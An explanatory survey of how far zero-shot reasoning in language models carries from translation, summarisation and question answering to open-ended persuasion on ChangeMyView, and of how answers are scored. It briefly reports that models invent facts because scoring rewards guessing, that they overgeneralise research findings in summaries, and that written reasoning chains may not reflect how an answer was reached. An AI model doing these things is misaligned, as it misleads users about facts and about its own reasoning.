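# Zero-shot reasoning in large language models: how far it extends from structured tasks to open-ended questions

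## What zero-shot and open-ended mean, and how answers are scored

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. A user gives the model a prompt, which is the text it continues. Researchers call a prompt zero-shot when it contains an instruction and the material to work on but no worked examples. Zero-shot reasoning is the use of such a prompt for a problem that requires the model to combine several facts or steps, not just recall something. Models do many tasks well with zero-shot prompts, including translation. It is harder to say how well they handle open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers and no answer key, partly because people disagree about how to score the answers.

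### Prompts with and without examples

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a model for a task, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and varied only the prompt. Their few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples, their one-shot prompts contained one, and their zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction in ordinary language. Their illustration, reprinted in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, asks the model to translate "cheese" from English into French. The few-shot version first shows the model a few finished pairs, such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer".

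They also warned that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard". For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200 metres, with no further guidance, can't know which columns to include. An example in the prompt helps the model find the answer and also shows what kind of answer the asker wants. So a bad zero-shot answer to a loosely worded question may come from a wrong guess about the request rather than from poor reasoning.

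A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a sufficiently large model will produce such reasoning without extra training if the examples in its prompt include the working. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and put "Let's think step by step" after the question. Once the model had written its working, they gave it the question and the working again with a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that a program could extract the result. They used the same "step by step" sentence for every task they tried, and it raised accuracy on multi-step arithmetic several times over.

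Here is one arithmetic question in each form.

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A tray holds 4 rows of 6 eggs. Nine eggs break. How many are whole? |
| Few-shot | A shelf holds 3 boxes of 12 pencils. Seven go missing. How many are left? 29. A bus has 5 rows of 4 seats. Passengers fill six. How many are free? 14. *Then the egg question.* |
| Few-shot chain of thought | The same two examples with their working ("3 boxes of 12 make 36, and 36 minus 7 is 29"; "5 rows of 4 make 20, and 20 minus 6 is 14"). *Then the egg question.* |
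| Zero-shot chain of thought | *The egg question*, followed by "Let's think step by step." |
| Reasoning model | *The egg question* alone. The model writes out its working unprompted. |

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) defines a reasoning model as one whose developers have used reinforcement learning to make it produce a chain of thought before its final answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) count GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 among these models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Developers usually use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards only answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum or code that passes its tests. No program can check in the same way whether a reply would change a stranger's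 mind, so it is unclear how far this training helps with open-ended questions. De Haan and colleagues also caution that the written chain does not always contain the reasoning that led to the answer.

Strictly, zero-shot excludes any training on the particular task. That condition is now hard to meet, because developers train models on every common kind of instruction, and the text the models learn from is full of translations and summaries. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model that succeeds from a prompt has learned the task on the spot or recognised a pattern from its training. A zero-shot success therefore shows that the model can do the task without examples in the prompt, but not that the task was new to it.

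### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, intentions, emotions and knowledge to others and using them to explain or predict their behavior. Leslie (1994) credits the term to Premack and Woodruff's 1978 article about chimpanzees. The standard illustration is the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

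Sally will look in the basket because she did not see the move and falsely believes the marble is still there. Anyone who answers "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of where Sally thinks it is. Children start to get this right at about four. A story like this, in which a character misses a change and the question is what the character believes or will do, is called a false-belief test.

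Sally's belief is first-order because it is about a marble. A second-order belief is about somebody else's belief, and children take another one to three years to pass tests of it. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) explain the difference with a longer story in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes out. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do this through the window, but she does not notice him. The second-order question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look.

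The answer is the drawer. A child who says "the toy box" is wrong, but the answer doesn't show how the child went wrong, because the toy box is both where the chocolate is and where Murat will actually look. Arslan and colleagues therefore used a version with one more step, in which Murat and Ayla's mother finds the chocolate and puts it in the TV stand while both are away. In this version, a child who reports the facts says "the TV stand", and a child who has worked out Murat's belief, but not what Ayla thinks it is, says "the toy box". The researchers tested 72 children aged five and six. Only 17% of the answers were correct, and 65% of the wrong ones stopped at Murat's belief. The design is also relevant to language models, because a score of right or wrong doesn't show whether a model reported the facts or stopped at Murat's belief.

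De Haan and colleagues take two requirements for any valid test of theory of mind from the psychological literature. First, the other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, since otherwise the test-taker could pass by reporting their own view. Second, no simpler process should be enough to produce the right answer. The second requirement is the difficult one for language models, because a published story may have been in their training text.

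### The contrast

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-Like Reasoning?*, Amirizaniani, Martin and colleagues (2024) say that language models excel at structured tasks, namely summarisation, question answering and translation, but show limits in zero-shot reasoning that has to take in another person's mental state. Earlier researchers had mostly tested this kind of reasoning with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so Amirizaniani and colleagues used open-ended ones. They had three models, including GPT-4, write replies to posts on a forum called ChangeMyView.

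### How ChangeMyView works

ChangeMyView is a section of the discussion site Reddit that opened in January 2013. People post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue them out of it. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules. Posters must explain the reasons for their view in at least 500 characters and answer challengers promptly. Challengers may not post low-effort replies, such as a bare link. Moderators enforce these rules, and the arguments are better than most arguments online.

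If a comment changes a poster's view, the poster replies to it with a delta (Δ, the mathematical symbol for change) and explains how the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. *ARGUS* (2026) reproduces an example in which the poster argues that "be yourself" is useless advice before a date, since anyone who could wish away their nerves would already have done so. One of the replies won a delta.

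The meaning of a delta count depends partly on who awards the deltas. Under the forum's rules, as quoted by The Next Web (2019), any reader whose view has changed should award one, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster. The amount of change required is also somewhat loose. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, distinguish full reversals, modifications of the view, and concessions, where the poster grants a good point without fully changing their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) is stricter. Its prompt for models that predict deltas requires that the original claim no longer fully represent what the poster believes, whether through a total shift or a substantial adjustment.

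Tan and colleagues found that about 70% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster ended without the poster giving a delta. Posters who gave any deltas gave 1.5 on average. If that average also holds for these busy discussions, each one yields about 0.45 deltas across ten or more replies, so fewer than one human reply in twenty wins one. Most replies therefore earn no delta, and it would be a mistake to read that as a failure of reasoning.

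### Four differences in one

"Structured" against "open-ended" sounds like a single distinction. There are at least four in it:

- how many answers are acceptable;
- whether the answer lies in the input;
- whether the task requires understanding another mind;
- how someone scores the answer.

They come apart as soon as one looks at particular tasks.

| Task | Acceptable answers | Is the answer in the input? | Another mind to understand? | Usual scoring |
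|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a paragraph | Several, close in meaning | The meaning is, the wording is not | Seldom | Overlap with a human translation, or human rating |
| "Where will Sally look?" | One | Yes, by inference from the story | Yes | Answer key |
| Reply to a ChangeMyView post | Very many | The poster's reasons are, the counterarguments are not | Probably, to do it well | Overlap, rating or deltas |
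| Write a poem about rain | No clear limit | No | No | Human or model preference |

Some of these entries are matters of degree. Translating a joke requires guessing what the writer meant, and writing a poem to comfort a grieving sister involves thinking about her state of mind, unlike writing a poem about rain. Summarisation, which Amirizaniani and colleagues count as structured, allows many good answers and usually has no answer key, so in those respects it is closer to the poem than to the false-belief question.

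The "probably" entry for ChangeMyView is somewhat doubtful. The forum easily meets the requirement that the other person's view differ from the challenger's, but it is much less clear that it meets the requirement that no simpler approach would work. For example, a challenger might win a delta by listing the standard objections to a smoking ban without considering the person who proposed it.

If a model does well at translation and badly on ChangeMyView, the drop in score could come from any of the four things, since all of them differ between the tests. To attribute the drop to other minds, one would need a pair of tasks that differ in little else. The Sally-Anne story provides one. "Where is the marble now?" and "Where will Sally look for it?" each have one right answer, which follows from the story and can be marked with a key, but only the question about Sally involves a belief. To see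 the effect of openness without another mind, one can compare a factual question with a poem about rain, though the scoring changes too. That is hard to avoid, because answers to a question with no key have to be marked some other way.

### Ways to score an open answer

The easiest way to score an answer is to compare it with answers that people wrote. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore use smaller language models to compare meanings, so that "car" and "automobile" count as close. These reference-overlap metrics make the most sense where good answers resemble one another, as good translations of a sentence do.

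Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE-L can badly misjudge arguments. If the reference answer is "Speed limits save lives because drivers know what to expect," replacing "save" with "cost" reverses the claim but still scores 0.9 on ROUGE-L, because nine of the ten words match in order. "People brake and merge safely when everyone's pace is predictable" makes roughly the original point but scores zero. Meaning-based metrics should handle the paraphrase better, but a high score still means only that a reply resembles the human ones, so a good argument that none of the human writers thought of will lose marks.

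Tan and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. Someone posted that drivers should be free to choose their own speed, so long as they aren't reckless. Two people objected in replies that shared a relatively large amount of vocabulary. One asked who decides what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame after a crash. The other, the only one to win a delta, described a driver at 65 miles an hour coming up behind one at 40 with barely enough time to react.

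Human rating avoids the comparison with a reference text. Assessors read each answer and judge it against a criterion, for instance whether the reasoning is sound and relevant. They will disagree, and researchers need to know how much of their agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

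Suppose two assessors each say yes or no to 100 replies. They both say yes to 20 and both say no to 60. They disagree on the other 20, each saying yes to ten of them. Observed agreement is therefore 0.80. Each assessor says yes 30 times, so by chance they would agree on yes with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and on no with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, a total of 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

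Raw agreement can also be 80% when the assessors agree only on rejections: both say no to 80 replies, and each says yes to ten that the other rejects. Chance agreement then rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. The 80% figure doesn't show that these two assessors have no common idea of what a good reply is.

Raters agree more easily on coarser scales, but those scales capture less detail. Amirizaniani and colleagues reached a kappa they considered acceptable, 0.66, only when their assessors used a yes-or-no scale, which gives a barely adequate reply the same mark as a brilliant one. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that raters are measuring the right thing. Two logicians might agree that an argument is valid even though it doesn't persuade the person it addresses.

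A rubric, a written list of criteria for the grader, reduces disagreement about scores. De Haan and colleagues use a simple one for explanations of a character's behaviour, which gives no points for incorrect reasoning and one point for reasoning close to the right answer. This works because the story has a right answer. For a ChangeMyView reply, somebody would have to decide in advance what a good reply contains, and a reply that was good in some other way would get no credit.

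Researchers often give the rubric to a model judge, a language model that grades or ranks the answers. A model judge is fast and cheap, but it may miss the same things as the model it grades. That makes it a questionable choice for testing whether models misread people, and there is some reason to worry that they do. Freeborn and colleagues asked two versions of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, to forecast from unfinished ChangeMyView discussions whether a delta would follow, and the forecasts were worse than the reference forecast. This is weak evidence about the judges of late 2026, because forecasting from half a conversation differs from grading a finished reply and Llama 3.1 is an old model by now.

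Another way to score an answer is to measure its effect on the reader, without using graders. Deltas do this, and they come from the person whose view the reply was meant to change. But they measure persuasion, and a false or manipulative reply can persuade. Freeborn and colleagues found that replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to win a delta, while those that relied on logical reasoning and evidence were slightly less likely to. An assessor with a checklist for sound logic might well rank the same replies in the opposite order. Freeborn and colleagues also think that a yes-or-no signal from one person almost certainly misses smaller shifts of opinion.

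Whether a reply earns a delta also depends on factors that have little to do with the quality of its argument. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. In pairs of replies on similar topics, one with a delta and one without, length alone predicted which had the delta about 60% of the time. The original poster's openness to persuasion matters too, and outsiders can't easily account for it. Human annotators shown two original posts did no better than chance at picking the author who was open to persuasion.

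## Summarisation, translation and question answering without examples

Amirizaniani and colleagues tested their three models only on replies to ChangeMyView posts. They relied on earlier papers for their contrasting claim that language models excel at summarising, translating and answering questions. That claim holds up fairly well for news summaries and for translation between widely written languages. It is much weaker for questions that a model must answer from memory, and several of the papers they cite don't really support it.

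### From GPT-2 to instruction tuning

In 2019 models could barely do these tasks without examples. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). The model had learned only to predict the next word in about eight million web pages. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. Measured by word overlap with human summaries, the results were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 correctly answered about 4% of a set of real search-engine questions.

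GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Brown and colleagues reported that it answered 64% of the questions in a trivia test correctly from a zero-shot prompt and 71% from a few-shot one. Examples helped more with translation from English into French, raising its score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, from 25 to 33.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions and paired with good answers, removed much of the need for examples. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing datasets in this form and grouped them into clusters of similar tasks. They trained a model on all but one cluster, then tested it on the one left out. The model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets although it was somewhat smaller. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot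 Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with a much smaller model, T0, which often beat models up to 16 times its size.

Instruction tuning on one set of tasks can help with others because it teaches the model to follow instructions, which is useful for any task. A model that has only learned to continue text can have learned plenty of French and still respond badly to "Translate this sentence into French", because on the web that line might come from a worksheet, where the most likely continuation is another exercise. The FLAN experiments fit this explanation. Performance on held-out tasks improved as the researchers added clusters of training tasks, and it was much worse when they trained on the same data without the instructions. But in models with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) or fewer, tuning made performance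 on held-out tasks worse. The researchers suspected that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

FLAN's training data had separate clusters of tasks for translation and summarisation, but none for persuading people to change their opinions. Developers have since trained models on a far wider range of requests, but a model from 2024 had probably still been trained much more on summarisation than on persuasion. This difference in training could explain some of the gap in performance between the two.

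### Translation

Translation has the best evidence because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a public contest every year. The subtitles of its reports give a rough history. The 2023 report was subtitled "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) was subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet", and the 2025 report was subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

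Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems from that 2025 round in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They collected recent texts, mostly from early 2025, to reduce the chance that the texts had appeared in a model's training data. For news, speech and social media, they used a program to estimate from the source text alone how hard each document would be to translate, and kept the hardest ones. Human translators wrote reference versions. Professional annotators then scored the output for half of the 30 language pairs, in most cases by marking errors.

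Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. The human references were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs, so in the other nine, annotators preferred at least one system's translation to the human one. This is strong evidence that models translate well, though a reference translation is one person's work and not the best that people can do.

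Kocmi and colleagues also found that the best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Speech was the hardest material, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Literary texts were the easiest, but the organisers had too few of them to select for difficulty. The English literary text was two chapters of a story from a fan-fiction site.

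Automatic scores were a poor guide to the winner. They ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably below the best systems. The newest results may have the same problem, since most of them come from model judges.

By 2026, developers had some difficulty finding texts hard enough for translation models to learn from. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model from Cohere. After only the first stage of training, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so the developers filtered out the easy ones. But human evaluators found that early versions struggled with tone, formality and idioms. A translator choosing between the formal and informal "you" in Spanish, for example, has to judge the speaker's relationship to the listener.

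Error rates on everyday material can be higher than the contest results suggest. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Hunyuan team at the Chinese company Tencent examined 5,000 translations by its previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them, and omissions or additions in 21%. The new model cut the share with mistranslations by 43% and the share with omissions or additions by 74%, to between 5% and 6%. A reader who doesn't know the source language is unlikely to notice an omission in a fluent translation.

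Languages with little written material online are harder to assess. The Tencent team used two automatic graders, both built on language models, to score translations out of 100. The first two columns of scores below are for translation between English and a range of mostly well-resourced languages. The last two are for translation between Mandarin and each of Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese.

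| Model | English pairs, TransRubric | English pairs, GEMBA | Mandarin pairs, TransRubric | Mandarin pairs, GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.9 | 91.7 | 73.1 | 55.3 |

All three models do well with English. For the Mandarin pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol loses 3 points by one grader and 20 by the other. It may translate these languages nearly as well, or it may translate them much worse while one grader misses the errors. The stricter grader may also judge them poorly. When Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere rewarded their model during training according to a model judge's scores, it got worse at a few low-resource languages, and they blamed the judge's weakness in those languages.

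Another problem with the TransRubric scores is that they average the judgements of two models, one of which, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also received the highest overall TransRubric score. It came fourth by GEMBA. The choice of languages can also inflate results. Rajaee and colleagues (2025), in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, conclude that the languages in current multilingual test sets tend to make models look better at low-resource languages than they are.

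### Summaries

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked human raters to assess news summaries by ten language models. The raters judged how coherent and relevant each summary was, and whether it was faithful, meaning that the article supported everything in it. Instruction tuning mattered more than model size for the zero-shot summaries.

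The study also found problems with the reference summaries normally used to score models. In one standard dataset, each article's "summary" is its own opening sentence, which often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the text. Raters judged fewer than half of those references faithful. A metric based on overlap with the reference could therefore penalise a model for omitting facts that were missing from the text it was given. The researchers instead paid freelance writers to summarise 100 articles and had raters compare the results with a model's summaries. The raters liked the two about equally well, even though the freelancers paraphrased more.

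News articles are fairly easy to summarise because they are short and put the important facts first, but research papers are harder. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported, as when "the drug helped patients in this trial" becomes "the drug helps patients". Three of the models, including GPT-4o, overgeneralised in this way in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of this error were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and most models still overgeneralised when the prompt asked for accuracy. A casual rater can easily miss the error because the broader sentence is usually shorter and reads better.

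### Questions with one right answer

"Question answering" covers two tasks. In one, the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. In the other, often called closed-book, the model gets only the question and has to recall the answer from training, which models do much less reliably.

*Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a closed-book test of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that nobody should dispute. A model grader marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compared two of OpenAI's newer models on the same test. The first three rows below come from the 2024 paper and the last two from the 2025 paper.

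| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

These rates are much worse than users would see with ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that an earlier GPT model had answered incorrectly at least once, and the models had no access to a search engine. Still, the last two rows show a real difference in behaviour. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that this kind of scoring is one reason models invent facts, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does.

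Search reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of them. The assistants have changed since then, so the figure is a better guide to 2025 than to late 2026.

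SimpleQA is about as structured as a task can be. Each question has one acceptable answer, which is checked against a key, and the task doesn't involve another person's thinking. Yet GPT-4o, a successor to the best model in the ChangeMyView study, got most of the questions wrong. SimpleQA prompts don't contain the answer, whereas summarisation and translation prompts include the text the model has to work from.

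### What the 2024 study cites

Amirizaniani and colleagues cite seven works for the claim that models handle structured tasks well. Three are about summarisation:

- Ahmed and Devanbu (2022), in *Few-Shot Training LLMs for Project-Specific Code-Summarization*, wrote descriptions of computer code, and they gave the model examples.
- Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, studied how expressions of uncertainty carry over from a text to its summary.
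- Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Medical Evidence Summarization*, did use zero-shot prompts. They warned that GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT could write summaries that contradicted the evidence, and that the models struggled to pick out the important points.

The two papers on question answering are more relevant here. *Let the LLMs Talk* (Abbasiantaeb, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used zero-shot prompts to have one model question another about a topic, and the answers compared well with those of people. *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?* (Yiming Tan, Min and colleagues, 2023) tested the GPT family on questions that specialised systems answer from a database. The GPT models did better than those systems on some datasets and clearly worse on others.

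The two citations for translation are the 2023 WMT report and *Characterised LLMs Affect its Evaluation of Summary and Translation* (Lu and Lin, 2023). The WMT report's subtitle is lukewarm about LLMs, and GPT-4's translations in that contest came from prompts with five examples, so they weren't zero-shot. Lu and Lin's paper is about models that grade translations and summaries, not models that write them.

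In their conclusion, Amirizaniani and colleagues refer to the proficiency of Zephyr-7B, Llama2-Chat-13B and GPT-4 in summarisation, translation and question answering. GPT-4 appears in the literature on these tasks, but the other two are small open models, and the cited works give little reason to think that they were proficient at all three. A model that replies poorly on ChangeMyView might also summarise poorly, but nobody can tell without running both tasks on the same model. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a later benchmark that would allow this comparison, covering translation, summarisation and open-ended writing across 30 languages.

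The sources cited as evidence of weakness are also mixed. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article "AI Outperforms Humans in Theory of Mind Tests", Eliza Strickland mainly reported that GPT-4 had matched or beaten people on most of the tests, though she also reported a weakness in recognising social blunders. Amirizaniani and colleagues cite the article twice, first for the limitations of models and then as agreeing with their own finding that even advanced models are inadequate. They also list Kosinski's 2023 paper *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* among studies that show the limitation, but later say, correctly, that their results contradict it.

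Despite these slips, the claim that models are weak in this area has support. Two other works on Amirizaniani and colleagues' list, *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) and *Hi-ToM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 and its contemporaries had trouble following what different characters know and believe. The claim that models are strong in this area also has decent support, but mostly from studies that Amirizaniani and colleagues don't cite.

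### Many good translations

Summaries and translations also have many acceptable answers, so that does not seem to explain the contrast. In Zhang and colleagues' study, freelancers and models wrote noticeably different summaries of the same articles, and raters liked both. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere relied on this variety in translation to teach their model to follow a customer's glossary. They had a language model replace the names and terms in a reference translation with equally valid alternatives and leave the rest unchanged.

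People who judge translations disagree a good deal about which is best. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators gave 651 translations between Chinese and English scores out of 100, and the scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of nearly 16 points. When asked which of two translations of a text was better, the average annotator agreed with an expert-revised consensus 55% of the time, not much more often than chance. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also describes the evaluation of translations as highly subjective. On some tasks, it found no detectable difference between how much models agreed with people and how much people agreed with each other.

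Two human translations can also rank far apart. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), Kim, Park and Kim present an automatic judge and use it to rank the 2026 contest entries in each language pair. Translations that people made by correcting a draft had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may have rewarded the extra polish, or it may have favoured text that began as machine output. Kim and colleagues left the question to the human evaluation.

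Models translate and summarise well even though both tasks have many acceptable answers, so having many acceptable answers can't by itself explain why models fail. SimpleQA shows that having a single acceptable answer doesn't guarantee success either. The results fit better with the explanation that models do better when the input contains the answer. A source text limits what a good translation can say, however many ways there are to word it, while a ChangeMyView post doesn't supply the counterargument. It remains unclear how much of the difficulty of answering a post comes from having to understand the poster.

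Variety makes scoring harder, even for translation. *Hy-MT3* reports how well several automatic measures correlated with human scores on the 2026 contest data. The best model judges reached a correlation of about 0.83, and a simple count of matching character sequences reached 0.75. BERTScore, one of the measures that Amirizaniani and colleagues used on ChangeMyView replies, reached 0.68.

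## Step-by-step reasoning, prompted and trained

Working step by step helps models with arithmetic and logic. It may also help them reply to a ChangeMyView post, since the post doesn't supply the counterarguments. On open-ended questions, telling a model to plan its answer adds little on average. Training it to reason before it answers helps more, at least when other models grade the answers.

### Where "Let's think step by step" helps

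Kojima and colleagues tested their two-stage prompt on 12 datasets, mostly with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. They compared it with an ordinary zero-shot prompt that asked for the answer directly. These are seven of the results.

| Dataset | Task | Answer at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Word problems with several steps of arithmetic | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | More word problems with several steps | 10.4% | 40.7% |
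| AddSub | Word problems with one step | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| Last Letter | Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Coin Flip | Following a coin that people flip or leave alone | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 68.8% | 64.6% |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps | 12.7% | 54.8% |

The gain on StrategyQA comes from a misleadingly low score without reasoning. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so 12.7% suggests that the program often failed to find a usable answer in the model's output. When the researchers ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. The same change raised the Coin Flip score without reasoning to 53.8%, but adding reasoning still raised it to 87.8%.

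The prompt helped with problems that had several steps, each depending on the one before. As the researchers expected, it didn't help with one-step arithmetic. It also didn't help with commonsense questions, and small models didn't benefit from it at all. The wording mattered less than whether it led the model to write out its working. On MultiArith, "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no added phrase.

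Some of the errors on CommonsenseQA are debatable. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the options include "child's room" and "house". The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and answered "house". The correct answer in the key is "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly. Kojima and colleagues noticed that the reasoning on this dataset was often sensible even when the final choice was wrong. A question about everyday life may have several defensible answers even if its key allows only one, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to choose one of the others.

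### Gains by type of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, checked whether this pattern held more widely. Among 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct ones, in 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompts raised average performance by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, average performance rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

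Because papers differ in their models and prompts, the researchers also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The average zero-shot accuracies were as follows.

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
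| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" means drawing inferences in ordinary language that go beyond simple common sense, as in reading comprehension or solving a murder mystery. Even on tests of knowledge, the gain from step-by-step reasoning comes largely from mathematics. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from items in which the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign.

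To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split problems into planning and execution. They had models turn a word problem into a short Python program, which served as the plan. The model then either gave the answer directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, a computer ran the program. Most of the benefit of chain of thought came from carrying out the steps and keeping track of the results, and little came from having a plan. The computer carried out the steps better than the models did. An argument about whether to ban smoking has few such steps. Its difficulty is mostly in choosing what to say, which is closer to planning.

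Chain of thought gave different results on the two datasets that concern other people. SiQA has multiple-choice questions about social situations, such as how someone will feel after an argument. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.9% with chain of thought. In the object-placement part of MuSR, people move things around while others may or may not be watching, and the question is where someone would look for an item. The average rose from 49.1% to 57.6%, and GPT-4o's score rose from 45.3% to 67.6%. Much of this second task, a longer relative of the Sally-Anne story, is keeping track of who saw what, while guessing someone's feelings involves less record-keeping. Writing the record down probably helps for the same reason that writing out the steps helps with arithmetic.

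Only one of the 20 datasets, BiGGen Bench, asks for long free-form answers. The researchers told models to plan the answer before writing it, then passed only the answer to a model judge, which graded it from 1 to 5. On average, the share of answers with a grade of 4 or 5 went from 71.5% to 72.3%. But the average hides large differences between models:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 79.3% to 91.4%.
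- Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 67.1% to 78.7%.
- GPT-4o Mini fell from 77.7% to 70.3%.
- Qwen 2 7B, a small model, fell from 69.9% to 46.2%.

Planning may therefore improve answers to open-ended questions. Some of the strongest models of 2024 seem to have benefited quite a lot from it, though the evidence comes from one dataset with one judge.

### Models that already reason

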